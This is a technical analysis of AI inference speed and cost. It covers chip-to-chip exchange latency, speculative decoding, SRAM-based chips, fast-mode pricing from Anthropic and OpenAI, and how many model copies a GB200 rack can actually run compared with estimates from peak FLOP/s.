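Measurements in *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) help to settle which delay is realistic. The paper works out the shortest possible all-reduce on GB200s from the time it takes to move a single 128-byte piece of data. Each chip loads the data from its cache (0.31 microseconds), writes it to the other chips' caches (0.79 microseconds), and loads what the others have sent (0.31 microseconds), for a total of 1.4 microseconds. In principle, the number of chips doesn't matter, because each chip can write to all the others at the same time.

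With their software, the delay was within 7% of this limit on 2 chips and within about 70% on 64 chips, where it was roughly 2.4 microseconds. The delay therefore grows with the number of chips, but much more slowly than in Erdil's ring. For large groups, the 1.5 microseconds in the NVIDIA study is close to the hardware limit, although no one has reached it on 64 chips. The 0.2 microseconds for small groups is far below the limit for these chips, and Davies and colleagues based it on other kinds of hardware.

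These results also suggest that Erdil's speed limits are too low for new racks. Suppose 64 GB200s run Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and need two exchanges per layer, each taking 2.4 microseconds. For each token, the 160 exchanges take 0.38 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 0.27 milliseconds, so a lone copy could reach about 1,500 tokens per second. This is a best case, because 2.4 microseconds is the time for a tiny message and the calculation ignores everything else that slows the chips down.

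Much of the progress in 2026 came from removing barriers, the steps where all the chips signal to each other and wait. Most software uses barriers to ensure that no chip reads the others' results before they are fully written. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a barrier on B300s takes 4.33 microseconds, while an entire well-designed exchange of 1 KB takes 3.33. In its method, each block of data includes a marker showing that the block is complete, so the receiver can use it immediately. Shen and colleagues use a similar method.

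*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) lets chips start fetching data before confirming it is ready. A marker sent with the data shows whether it was ready, and if it wasn't, the chips repeat the exchange. This seldom adds much delay, because chips doing identical work reach the same point at nearly the same time.

All three groups made exchanges much faster, but the gain in tokens per second was smaller.

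| Chips | Change in exchange time | Change in generation speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB200s | 11.0 to 2.4 microseconds | 8.7% less time per token | Shen and colleagues |
| 8 H200s | up to 52% less | 13% to 19% more tokens per second | Taneja and colleagues |
| 8 B300s | 29% less (median) | 2% to 7% less time per token | Wang and colleagues |

The first result fits the earlier point about long contexts. Shen and colleagues ran eight copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a context of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. With two exchanges per layer, the faster software saves about 1.4 milliseconds per token. If that is 8.7% of the time, each token took about 16 milliseconds, most of it probably spent reading caches. In the B300 test, the exchanges together took 11.4% of the time, so even instant communication would have raised speed by little more than that.

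Newer chips don't always shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues found that a 1 KB exchange took 31% longer on the B300 than on the H100, although the B300 has more than twice the memory bandwidth. If this continues, the delay will make up a growing share of the time per token.

Faster exchanges alone won't make copies arbitrarily fast either. Davies and colleagues conclude that 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to generate several tokens in parallel. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that such changes could make models much faster. It suggests compressing models, merging their layers and building the weights directly into a chip. It guesses that a programming task that takes 1.5 seconds on very fast hardware could then take about 10 milliseconds. The essay gives no calculation for that number, but it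 is right that these limits come from present models and chips, not from physics.

### Exchange rates in real systems

The table converts measurements from two of these studies into exchange rates, for comparison with Steinhardt's rule. Its second column shows how many slow copies the same chips could run in place of each fast one.

| Change | Slow copies per fast copy | Measured speed-up | Speed-up under Steinhardt's rule |
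|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B: from 512 copies on 64 TPUs to 64 copies on 64 | 8 | 3.3× | 4× |
| PaLM 62B: from 512 copies on 8 TPUs to 32 copies on 16 | 32 | 7.0× | 10× |
| Llama 3.1 8B: from one copy on each of 8 H200s to one copy on all 8 | 8 | 1.9× | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-397B: from 256 copies on 8 H200s to one | 256 | a little over 3.5× | 40× |

The first two rows come fairly close to the rule, but they make it look more accurate than it is, because Pope and colleagues used 8-bit weights for the fast copies and 16-bit weights for the slow ones. With 16-bit weights for both, the speed-up for PaLM 540B is only 2.5-fold.

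The last two rows are much worse because they end with a single copy, where delay matters most. When Taneja and colleagues spread Llama 3.1 8B over eight H200s, the time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, and exchanges between chips took up 30% of the new time. They also timed the model without the exchanges, which ruins its answers but shows how much they slow it down. It ran 43% faster than with them, or about 2.7 times as fast as on one chip. The rest of the shortfall from an eightfold speed-up came from inside the chips, for example because each chip's share of the weights was too small to use its full memory bandwidth. A larger model would lose less, because each chip would have more to read between exchanges.

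The number of slow copies a company must give up for a faster one therefore depends heavily on its starting batch size. A company running a large batch can realistically trade eight copies for one that is about three times as fast, but shrinking an already small batch adds little speed. Pope and colleagues found that PaLM's batch could grow to 64 copies with a negligible effect on speed. In the NVIDIA study, slowing Llama 3 70B by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, allowed enough extra copies to raise the output per watt almost 30-fold.

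## Which methods and chips make copies faster, and what does the speed cost?

Smaller batches and larger serving groups shorten each pass through the model, but each copy still gets only one token per pass. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one pass. Some companies instead build chips that hold the weights in SRAM, which makes each pass much shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI now sell faster versions of their models at higher prices.

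### Drafting, checking and accepting

Speculative decoding makes decoding more like prefill, by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens so that the large one can process them together. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, described a cycle of four steps:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, one after another. The software records the probability q that the small model gave each one.
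2. The large model processes the whole draft in a single pass, which gives its own probability p for each token.
3. The software goes through the draft in order. It accepts a token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft. It replaces the rejected token with a random draw from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.

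This leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the large model would write "yes" and "no" equally often, while the small one writes "yes" 70% of the time. The software accepts a drafted "yes" with probability 50/70, so it keeps "yes" in 50% of all cases and rejects it in 20%. It accepts every drafted "no", which covers the other 30%. It replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", because only "no" is more likely under the large model than under the small one. This adds 20% to the 30%, so "no" also ends up at 50%.

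If the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gives it probability q, the token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q), and it replaces a rejected draft with probability max(0, p − q). These always add up to p, so a bad small model wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse.

In practice, the text can still differ with and without speculation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the answers differed in length even when the model always picked its most likely token. But the lengths also changed with the batch size when they used no speculation, so they attribute the differences to rounding in the chips' arithmetic rather than to speculation.

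### How many tokens a pass yields

Erdil assumes that the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a. Every pass yields at least one token, because a rejected draft gets a replacement. It yields a second token only if the software accepts the first (probability a), a third only if it accepts the first two (a²), and so on. With γ drafted tokens, the expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + a^(γ−1) = (1 − a^γ) / (1 − a)

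Erdil measured values of a between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a = 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields (1 − 0.33) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Leviathan and colleagues get 3.7 because they also count an extra token that the large model can add in the same pass when the software accepts the whole draft.

Drafting takes time too. If Llama 3 8B drafts for Llama 3 70B and reading the weights is the only limit on speed, each drafted token takes about 11% as long as a pass of the large model. The table applies Erdil's formula to this pair with a = 0.8, few copies and short contexts.

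| Tokens drafted | Tokens per pass | Speed-up | Large model's arithmetic per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.2× | 1.8× |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.1× | 2.2× |

Drafts longer than about seven tokens slow the copy down again, because the software usually rejects a token before the end of the draft. Even a very long draft yields at most 1 / (1 − a) tokens on average, which is five at this acceptance rate.

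Erdil's full model, which includes communication between chips, gives smaller gains for this pair. In one efficient arrangement, speculation makes Llama 3 70B 38% faster, raising its speed from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost. Erdil's text, however, gives the gain at a fixed cost as 66%. Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens per second and costs 12% more per token.

When cost doesn't matter, speculative decoding adds even less. It raises the top speed of Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights only from 152 to 189 tokens per second. A likely reason is that the small model has 32 layers to the large model's 80, even though it has only about a ninth of the weights. When delay between chips limits speed, drafting a token therefore takes closer to 40% of the large model's time per token than 11%.

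Drafting doesn't require a separate small model. EAGLE, a widely used method, adds a small network that drafts from the large model's internal results. Multi-token prediction is similar, but developers train the extra parts together with the model. The simplest method, n-gram lookup, searches the earlier text for the last few tokens and copies whatever followed them as the draft.

Keeping the drafter small matters most when the large model is fairly small. In tests by Liu and colleagues, drafting one token took about 12.5% as long as a forward pass of Llama 3 70B, but an estimated 37.5% as long as one of Qwen3-8B. Drafting three tokens lengthened each step by about 38% for the 70B model and more than doubled it for the 8B model.

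### Speculation in large batches

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, but a large batch already keeps them busy. If every copy checks five tokens in each step, 59 copies bring an H100 to its critical batch size of about 295 tokens. Beyond that, every additional token lengthens the step. With 300 copies, checking five tokens for each copy takes five times as long as producing one, but each copy gets only 3.4 tokens, so the copies would be faster without speculation.

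In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, each token in the draft needs its own experts, so a lone copy reads many more weights to check five tokens than to generate one. For the earlier hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, the reading grows 3.6-fold and the pass yields 3.4 tokens, so speculation gains nothing. At 300 copies, the chips already read nearly all the experts, so the extra tokens add hardly any reading. Arithmetic doesn't become the limit until about 1,800 copies each check five tokens.

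The table gives the ideal speed-up from five drafted tokens at a = 0.8, without the time for drafting.

| Copies | Dense model on H100s | Mixture-of-experts model on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4× | 0.9× |
| 30 | 3.4× | 1.7× |
| 100 | 2.0× | 3.0× |
| 300 | 0.7× | 3.4× |
| 1,000 | 0.7× | 3.4× |

If neighbouring tokens in a text tend to use the same experts, small batches of mixture-of-experts models do better than this.

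Measured gains are much smaller. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) tested several large models at NVIDIA with 32 copies and three-token drafts. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a programming agent based on Qwen3-8B. The table also includes results from Liu and colleagues for school maths problems.

| Model and drafting method | Copies | Tokens per pass | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
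| Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3 | 1 | no figure | over 2.5× | *AgentSpec* |
| Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3 | more than 32 | no figure | below 1× | *AgentSpec* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | 1 | no figure | 1.73× | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | 128 | no figure | 1.21× | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3 | 32 | 2.44 | 1.90× | Abramovich and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | 32 | 2.25 | 1.34× | Abramovich and colleagues |
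| DeepSeek R1, multi-token prediction | 32 | 2.55 | 1.45× | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next, multi-token prediction | 32 | 2.81 | 1.20× | Abramovich and colleagues |

The gain shrinks as batches grow in all the studies, but the batch size at which it disappears varies. Liu and colleagues still measured a gain at 128 copies, while drafting already slowed the agent in *AgentSpec* above 32. The studies used different models, tasks and drafters, and longer drafts would cause a slowdown at smaller batch sizes.

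Llama 3.3 70B is the only dense model in the NVIDIA tests, and it got the largest speed-up relative to the number of tokens accepted per pass. DeepSeek R1 got slightly more tokens from each pass but a much smaller speed-up. This matches the calculation for a batch of about 30, where a mixture-of-experts model has to read many extra experts. The comparison isn't clean, because the models also ran on different numbers of chips and some used different serving software.

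Abramovich and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models keep their gains from speculative decoding at larger batch sizes. Even so, the draft length that gave GPT-OSS-120B the most throughput fell from three tokens in small batches to one in large batches.

The speed-up also depends on the kind of text. DeepSeek R1 produced 2.76 tokens per pass for programming but 2.14 for role-play, where the next word is harder to guess. N-gram lookup slowed GPT-OSS-120B to less than a third of its normal speed across a varied set of tasks. But Liu and colleagues found that n-gram lookup beat EAGLE at editing code, where much of the answer repeats the prompt. With drafts of five tokens and heavy repetition, its speed-up was up to twice EAGLE's.

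Erdil assumes a constant acceptance rate, which is too optimistic for some drafters. With GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu, the rate fell from 92% for the first drafted token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. Liu and colleagues point out that Zhipu released only the part of the drafter that predicts one token ahead, so the software has to reuse that part for later tokens.

Drafting several alternatives at once does not avoid this problem in a busy service. For Qwen3-8B, a branching draft of 21 tokens raised the speed-up for one copy from 1.65-fold to 1.85-fold. At 64 copies, such drafts made every task slower than it was without speculation, because the large model spent so much time checking tokens that the software then rejected. Based on a simulation, Liu and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of drafting methods could reach a 4.9-fold speed-up.

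### Speculation with long contexts

With long contexts, the arithmetic units are idle even when the batch fills the memory. Speculative decoding can therefore help at any batch size, because the chip reads a copy's cache once to check all the tokens in its draft.

Eight H100s can hold 11 copies of Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context each, and each copy writes 42 tokens per second. Erdil suggests adding a drafter like Llama 3 8B but with multi-query attention, which keeps its cache small. The drafter's weights and caches would take up about 32 GB, leaving room for 10 copies of the large model. With drafts of five tokens and a = 0.8, each cycle would take 22.5 milliseconds for the large model and 6 for the drafter. While reading from memory, the chips could also do the arithmetic for checking the drafts, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Each copy would then write about 118 tokens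 per second, and a million tokens would cost about $3.80 instead of $10.

For a dense model with long contexts, speculative decoding can make copies both faster and cheaper to run, with almost no reduction in their number. It helps models like DeepSeek-V3 much less, because their latent attention already uses most of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

But the drafter has to stay accurate over the whole context. Abramovich and colleagues trained EAGLE-3 drafters on texts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and found that accuracy dropped quickly on longer inputs. Adjusting how the drafter represents positions recovered much of the loss. The drafter's own cache can also take up a lot of memory. A separate 0.6-billion-weight drafter increased the cache for Qwen3-8B from 144 to 256 KiB per token, while EAGLE-3 added only 4 KiB.

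### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole HBM once. A chip from Groq, a company that designs hardware for serving models, has no HBM. According to Erdil, it has about 230 MB of memory and up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, so it can read all of its memory in about 3 microseconds. But the H100 holds almost 350 times as much. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, which would need about 2,200 Groq chips or 7 H100s.

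Cerebras puts far more SRAM in one place by making a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), each wafer has 44 GB, and Cerebras splits models too large for one wafer across several. Each wafer permanently holds some of the layers, and tokens pass from wafer to wafer in order. A trillion weights at 4 bits take up 500 GB, so a model of that size needs 12 wafers.

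This avoids the slow reads from HBM and much of the delay between chips. GPUs that split every layer exchange results hundreds of times per token, but when each wafer holds whole layers, a token moves between wafers only 11 times.

But the 12 wafers have 528 GB in total, so only 28 GB remains after loading 500 GB of weights. If the caches also have to be in SRAM, very few copies with long contexts fit. The table compares the 12 wafers with a rack of 72 GB200s, which has about 12.9 TB left for caches after loading the same 500 GB of weights. It uses the cache sizes of several open models.

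| Cache design | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Copies on 12 wafers | Copies on one GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52 GB | 0 | about 250 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.5 GB | 8 | about 3,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.49 GB | about 57 | about 26,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.09 GB | about 310 | about 145,000 |

Eight copies wouldn't keep all 12 wafers busy. A copy can't start its next token until the previous one has passed through every wafer, so it uses only one wafer at a time, and at least 12 copies have to be in progress to keep them all busy. A thirteenth wafer would add 44 GB and raise the number of Kimi-style copies from 8 to about 20, so a provider would probably buy more than the minimum. Matching the rack's space for caches would take almost 300 more wafers.

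These counts measure what fits on each machine, not what it can serve at a useful speed or for a given price. A rack runs each copy slowly when its memory is full of caches, and a wafer costs a different amount from a GPU. A provider could also store waiting agents' caches outside the wafers.

Larger models need proportionally more wafers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, or 1.7 trillion with its optional speculative decoding module, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If every weight were stored at 4 bits, the model would need 19 wafers without the module and 20 with it.

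### What customers pay for speed

AI companies sell the same model at several speeds. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode doubles those prices to $16 and $80 and runs up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50 for Standard and twice that for Fast mode. OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide also describes its Fast mode as up to 2.5 times as fast. Customers who can wait pay half the Standard price for Astra through the Batch and Flex services.

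A copy that writes 2.5 times as fast as a standard one, at double the price per token, costs five times as much per hour. For the same money, a customer could run five standard copies, which together would produce twice as many tokens as the fast one.

The table uses output prices and the advertised maximum speeds. The last row shows Steinhardt's rule, under which speed quadruples when the cost doubles.

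| Service | Output price per million tokens, standard and fast | Speed-up | Speed-up divided by price increase | Standard copies for the price of one fast copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $25 and $150 | 2.5× | 0.4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 and $40 | 2.5× | 1.25 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 and $80 | 2.5× | 1.25 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 and $100 | 2.5× | 1.25 | 5 |
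| Steinhardt's rule | 1.6 times the cost | 2.5× | 1.6 | 4 |

Today's prices are surprisingly close to the rule, but probably by coincidence. When Anthropic introduced Fast mode for Opus 4.6, it charged six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, or three times during an introductory discount (Willison, 2026). By November, nine months later, it charged only double for its newer models. Hardware costs may have fallen in that time, but a round multiple shared by several products looks like a commercial decision.

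The standard service can also get faster without costing more when the model or the hardware behind it improves. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 at a 20% lower price.

For agents, the cost of a step depends on more than the price of output tokens. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, the median step in the *TraceLab* coding sessions costs about 4 cents. Most of that is for the 119,000 cached tokens, and only about a fifth is for output. Customers pay more for the whole step in fast mode, but Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers explains that it mainly speeds up the output, not the wait for the first token.

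Changing speed during a task can also be expensive. Fast and standard requests use separate caches, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for Claude Code, so Anthropic charges the full input price for the entire context on the first fast request in a conversation. For a 119,000-token context, that costs about $1.90 with Fable 5.2, compared with 2.4 cents to read it from the standard cache. The separate caches also suggest that Anthropic runs the two speeds on separate serving groups. That would fit the idea that fast copies run in smaller batches, but Anthropic says only that Fast mode uses the same model, configured to put speed before cost.

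### Ultrafast services

OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, uses different chips. In August 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. According to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* page, this is up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. The page also lists Ultrafast as 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, which implies roughly 68 and 150 tokens per second for those two. The comparison slightly favors Cerebras because it uses the highest speed for Ultrafast but typical speeds for the others.

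OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In Codex, Astra runs at up to 8 times its Standard speed, or 300 tokens per second.

Under Steinhardt's rule, a 14-fold speed-up would make each token about 3.7 times as expensive. When the preview began, OpenAI hadn't published a price to compare with this and was admitting customers from a waiting list, according to Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*.

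Tasks speed up less than token generation does. On GDP-Val, a test of office tasks, Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. If its tokens came 14 times as fast throughout, writing them must have taken about 88% of the original time, and the other 12% went to steps that didn't speed up, such as running tools. Even if writing tokens took no time, the tasks would then finish only about 9 times as fast.

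### What the prices can't show

A price includes a profit margin that outsiders can't see. For open models, anyone can rent the same chips and estimate the cost. Erdil did this for two Llama models in 2024 and found that providers charged less than twice the price of renting the GPUs. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for Claude or GPT, because their makers don't publish model sizes or batch sizes.

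Companies may also set the price of speed by what customers will pay. Erdil found that the speeds offered in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token about eight times as much when it came twice as fast. Such customers would value a 2.5-fold speed-up at almost 16 times the standard price, while Anthropic first charged only six times the standard price for it. Customers who run long tasks overnight would presumably pay almost nothing extra for speed, which is why one company can sell both fast and slow services.

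Anthropic and OpenAI ration their fastest services, so the prices don't show what speed would cost if everyone could have it. Anthropic sets separate limits on Fast mode and can turn requests away when it runs out of capacity. OpenAI selects Ultrafast customers based on their workload and its available capacity.

Measurements on a single type of chip avoid these problems. SemiAnalysis' public dashboard, *Inference Performance*, shows results for fixed-length requests alongside AgentX. The useful curve plots tokens per second per chip against tokens per second per copy. A single result, such as the one NVIDIA quotes for GPT-OSS-120B, gives only one point on that curve.

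*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with WiNGPT, a medical model, running on A800s, a Chinese-market version of the A100. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, which on the same hardware means 2.6 times the throughput. Six times as many copies shared that throughput, so each ran at 2.6/6, or 43%, of its earlier speed. Going from 48 requests back to 8 would replace every six slow copies with one that is 2.3 times as fast and costs 2.6 times as much per token.

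That is somewhat worse than the rate at which Anthropic and OpenAI sell Fast mode. Google's measurements of PaLM 540B are closer to that rate, at 3.3 times the speed for 2.4 times the cost per token. But shrinking the oversized batch of OPT-1.3B made each copy five times as fast and raised the cost per token by only about 20%. A provider whose standard service runs very large batches can therefore offer 2.5 times the speed for much less than double the cost, while one that already runs small batches may lose money if it charges double.

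Fixed-length benchmarks also need realistic text. Many use random tokens as prompts, which makes little difference for a dense model without speculation. Abramovich and colleagues found that, with speculation, random prompts overstated the throughput of GPT-OSS-120B by 23% on average. Some random prompts led the model to give stock replies that the drafter could easily guess. Random prompts also sent tokens to an unusual mix of experts, which distorted the results even without speculation.

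## How far does peak FLOP/s overstate the number of copies?

The quickest way to estimate how many copies a machine can run is to divide its peak FLOP/s by the operations per token, then by the speed of a copy. For a single copy on one H100, the first division gives about 60,000 tokens per second instead of 210. Even on a full rack, where thousands of copies share each read of the weights, the method gives almost 30 times too many copies with short prompts and hundreds of times too many with long ones.

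A rack of 72 GB200s can do 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second (720 PFLOP/s). Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, so each token needs 64 billion operations. At peak FLOP/s, the rack would therefore generate 11.25 million tokens per second, enough for about 321,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each.

The rack has too little memory to run 321,000 copies at once for most uses. The weights take up 0.5 TB of its 13.4 TB. If the copies shared the rest, each would have about 40 MB for its cache, enough for only about 1,100 tokens of context.

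### A more complete model of the rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled this case for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The table gives the time in milliseconds for b copies to complete one request each.

| Phase | Arithmetic | Reading and writing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × b | 0.9 + 0.0005 × b |
| Decoding | 0.5 × b | 868 + 0.5 × b |

The 868 milliseconds are for reading the weights 1,000 times. With chunked prefill, the arithmetic for one request can overlap with the memory reads for another. The total time for b copies is therefore the larger of the two columns' sums, which are 1.5 × b milliseconds for arithmetic and about 869 + 0.5 × b milliseconds for memory reads. The sums are equal at 869 copies. With more copies, arithmetic is the limit, and the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second.

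With 869 copies, each would write about 770 tokens per second, roughly as fast as OpenAI's Ultrafast service on Cerebras wafers. That is implausible for GPUs, and Epoch AI corrected the model using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public set of benchmarks. They gave three constants:

- The chips do arithmetic at 65% of their peak rate.
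- They read memory at 30% of their peak bandwidth.
- Each decoding step takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

The runs can separate these three effects because the fixed delay matters most in small batches, while the other two depend on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. Epoch AI chose the values that gave the smallest median errors in the time to the first token and the time per token after that. The 30% is low partly because it includes the time spent moving results between chips, which the model doesn't account for separately.

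The fixed delay and the lower bandwidth greatly reduce the speed of small batches. With these constants and no speculative decoding, 869 copies would each write about 105 tokens per second. The rack's highest throughput falls less, to about 400,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 11,400 copies at 35 tokens per second each, or about 1/28 of the simple count.

The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Before the correction, the model overestimated the measured results fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The fastest Kimi runs also used much less hardware than a full rack.

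Some of the rounded figures are inconsistent. The time for decoding arithmetic is 0.3 × b milliseconds in one place and 0.5 × b in another, and the rack's throughput before the correction is given as both 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second. The website gives the average context during decoding as half the sum of input and output, or 4,500 tokens. Epoch AI's newsletter has the right formula, the input plus half the output, which gives 8,500. None of these differences changes the result by much more than 15%, which is small compared with a 28-fold gap.

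### What the simple count leaves out

The simple count includes only the arithmetic done with the weights for output tokens, so it leaves out attention. For each new token it writes, Kimi K2.6 does about 8 million attention operations for every token already in the cache. This figure covers 64 heads in each of 61 layers and, like Epoch AI's, leaves out the numbers that record position. With 8,500 tokens of context, attention takes 68 billion operations per new token, slightly more than the 64 billion for the weights. Attention also uses 8-bit numbers, which the rack processes at half the 4-bit rate.

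The prompt adds many more operations, because each request has eight input tokens for every output token, and each input token also needs 64 billion operations for the weights. Attention takes fewer operations for input tokens, about 2 million per earlier token, because the chips can rebuild the ordinary keys and values once and use them for the whole prompt.

The table adds these causes one at a time for copies that write 35 tokens per second. It uses Epoch AI's three constants but leaves out speculative decoding.

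| Included in the count | Copies per rack, 8,000 input tokens | Copies per rack, 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens' arithmetic with the weights | 321,000 | 321,000 |
| Plus output tokens' attention | 103,000 | 9,700 |
| Plus prefill | 24,500 | 480 |
| Plus slower arithmetic and the fixed delay | 13,100 | 260 |
| Plus reading weights and caches at 30% of peak bandwidth | 12,000 | 260 |

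The last row for 8,000 tokens is close to Epoch AI's 11,400. Each cause's share of the gap depends partly on the order in which the table adds them, but with short prompts most of the gap clearly comes from work that the simple count leaves out. Attention and prefill cut the number of copies 13-fold, while everything that keeps the chips below their peak rates only halves it.

Memory bandwidth makes little difference here. Decoding alone leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, but processing eight input tokens for every output token keeps them busy. The rack could be using its arithmetic units well and still run only a small fraction of the copies estimated from its peak FLOP/s.

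With 128,000 input tokens, prefill takes about 95% of the arithmetic. The prompt is 16 times as long as one with 8,000 tokens, and each token has on average 16 times as many earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention arithmetic for the prompt grows 256-fold.

### The worldwide supply at different context lengths

Epoch AI applied the same model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. It assumed they were all in racks of 72, about 27,000 with GB200s and 21,000 with GB300s. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, measured in FLOP/s. The last two columns divide Epoch's estimates of supply by 35 tokens per second and by the 48,000 racks.

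| Input and output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Copies worldwide | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

For the same racks, the simple count gives about 19 billion copies regardless of context length. This is 33 times too many for the shortest requests and more than 1,300 times too many for the longest.

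These are copies of one open model, Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses from prices that it is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the same racks would probably run fewer copies of the leading closed models. But they might run more copies of a newer model with a smaller cache.

### When the prompt is already in the cache

Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn in which the model processes the whole prompt from the beginning. For the longest requests, the model therefore reads a novel's worth of text for every 1,000 tokens it writes. An agent rarely works that way, because most of its prompt is usually already in the cache.

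SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* illustrates this with a session of 20 requests. The last request takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Over the whole session, 92.6% of the input comes from the cache, a lower share than in the last request because the early requests process the instructions and files for the first time.

The next table repeats the 128,000-token case with different amounts of the prompt in the cache. In the rows where 92.6% of the prompt is cached, each request writes 444 tokens, the median in AgentX. Each limit, calculated with Epoch AI's constants, is the largest number of copies the rack could run at 35 tokens per second if that resource were the only constraint. In the rows with speculation, the model checks four drafted tokens per pass and gets three tokens from them on average. Drafting takes no time in this calculation.

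| Share of the prompt in the cache | Limit from arithmetic | Limit from bandwidth | Limit from capacity | Copies the rack can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 790 | 2,860 | 260 |
| 92.6% | 760 | 790 | 2,860 | 760 |
| All | 5,200 | 790 | 2,860 | 790 |
| 92.6%, with speculation | 830 | 2,980 | 2,860 | 830 |
| All, with speculation | 4,460 | 2,980 | 2,860 | 2,860 |

The number of copies varies by a factor of 11 across the rows, although the chips, model, context length and speed are the same in each. Even the highest count is less than 1% of the simple estimate of 321,000.

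The 7.4% of the input that isn't cached comes to about 9,500 tokens per request, or 21 for each token written. Speculation more than triples the number of copies when the whole prompt is cached, but adds less than a tenth when 92.6% is cached, because it doesn't speed up prefill. A later request like the one in SemiAnalysis' example, with about four new input tokens for each token written, falls between these cases.

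Bandwidth efficiency is another large source of uncertainty. According to SemiAnalysis, the benchmark's original fixed-length tests had 1,000 or 8,000 input tokens, so Epoch AI's 30% figure probably comes from contexts much shorter than an agent's. Reading one long cache may be more efficient than reading many small pieces of data. In tests by Recasens and colleagues, attention in large batches read from memory at more than 90% of the maximum rate. If the rack reached 60% efficiency overall, the bandwidth limit without speculation would rise from 790 copies to about 1,700.

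### Why the number of copies can grow faster than FLOP/s

An estimate based on peak FLOP/s can greatly overstate how many copies can run today and still understate how fast that number grows. This happens when newer machines improve most in the resource that limited the number of copies.

Scaling by FLOP/s from H100s to GB200s, for example, would understate the number of copies. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Suppose the whole 128,000-token prompt is in the cache and the server uses speculation as before. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, of which Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB. The remaining 140 GB holds 31 caches, or about 4 per chip, so someone scaling by FLOP/s would expect about 10 per GB200. The GB200 rack holds 2,860, or about 40 per chip.

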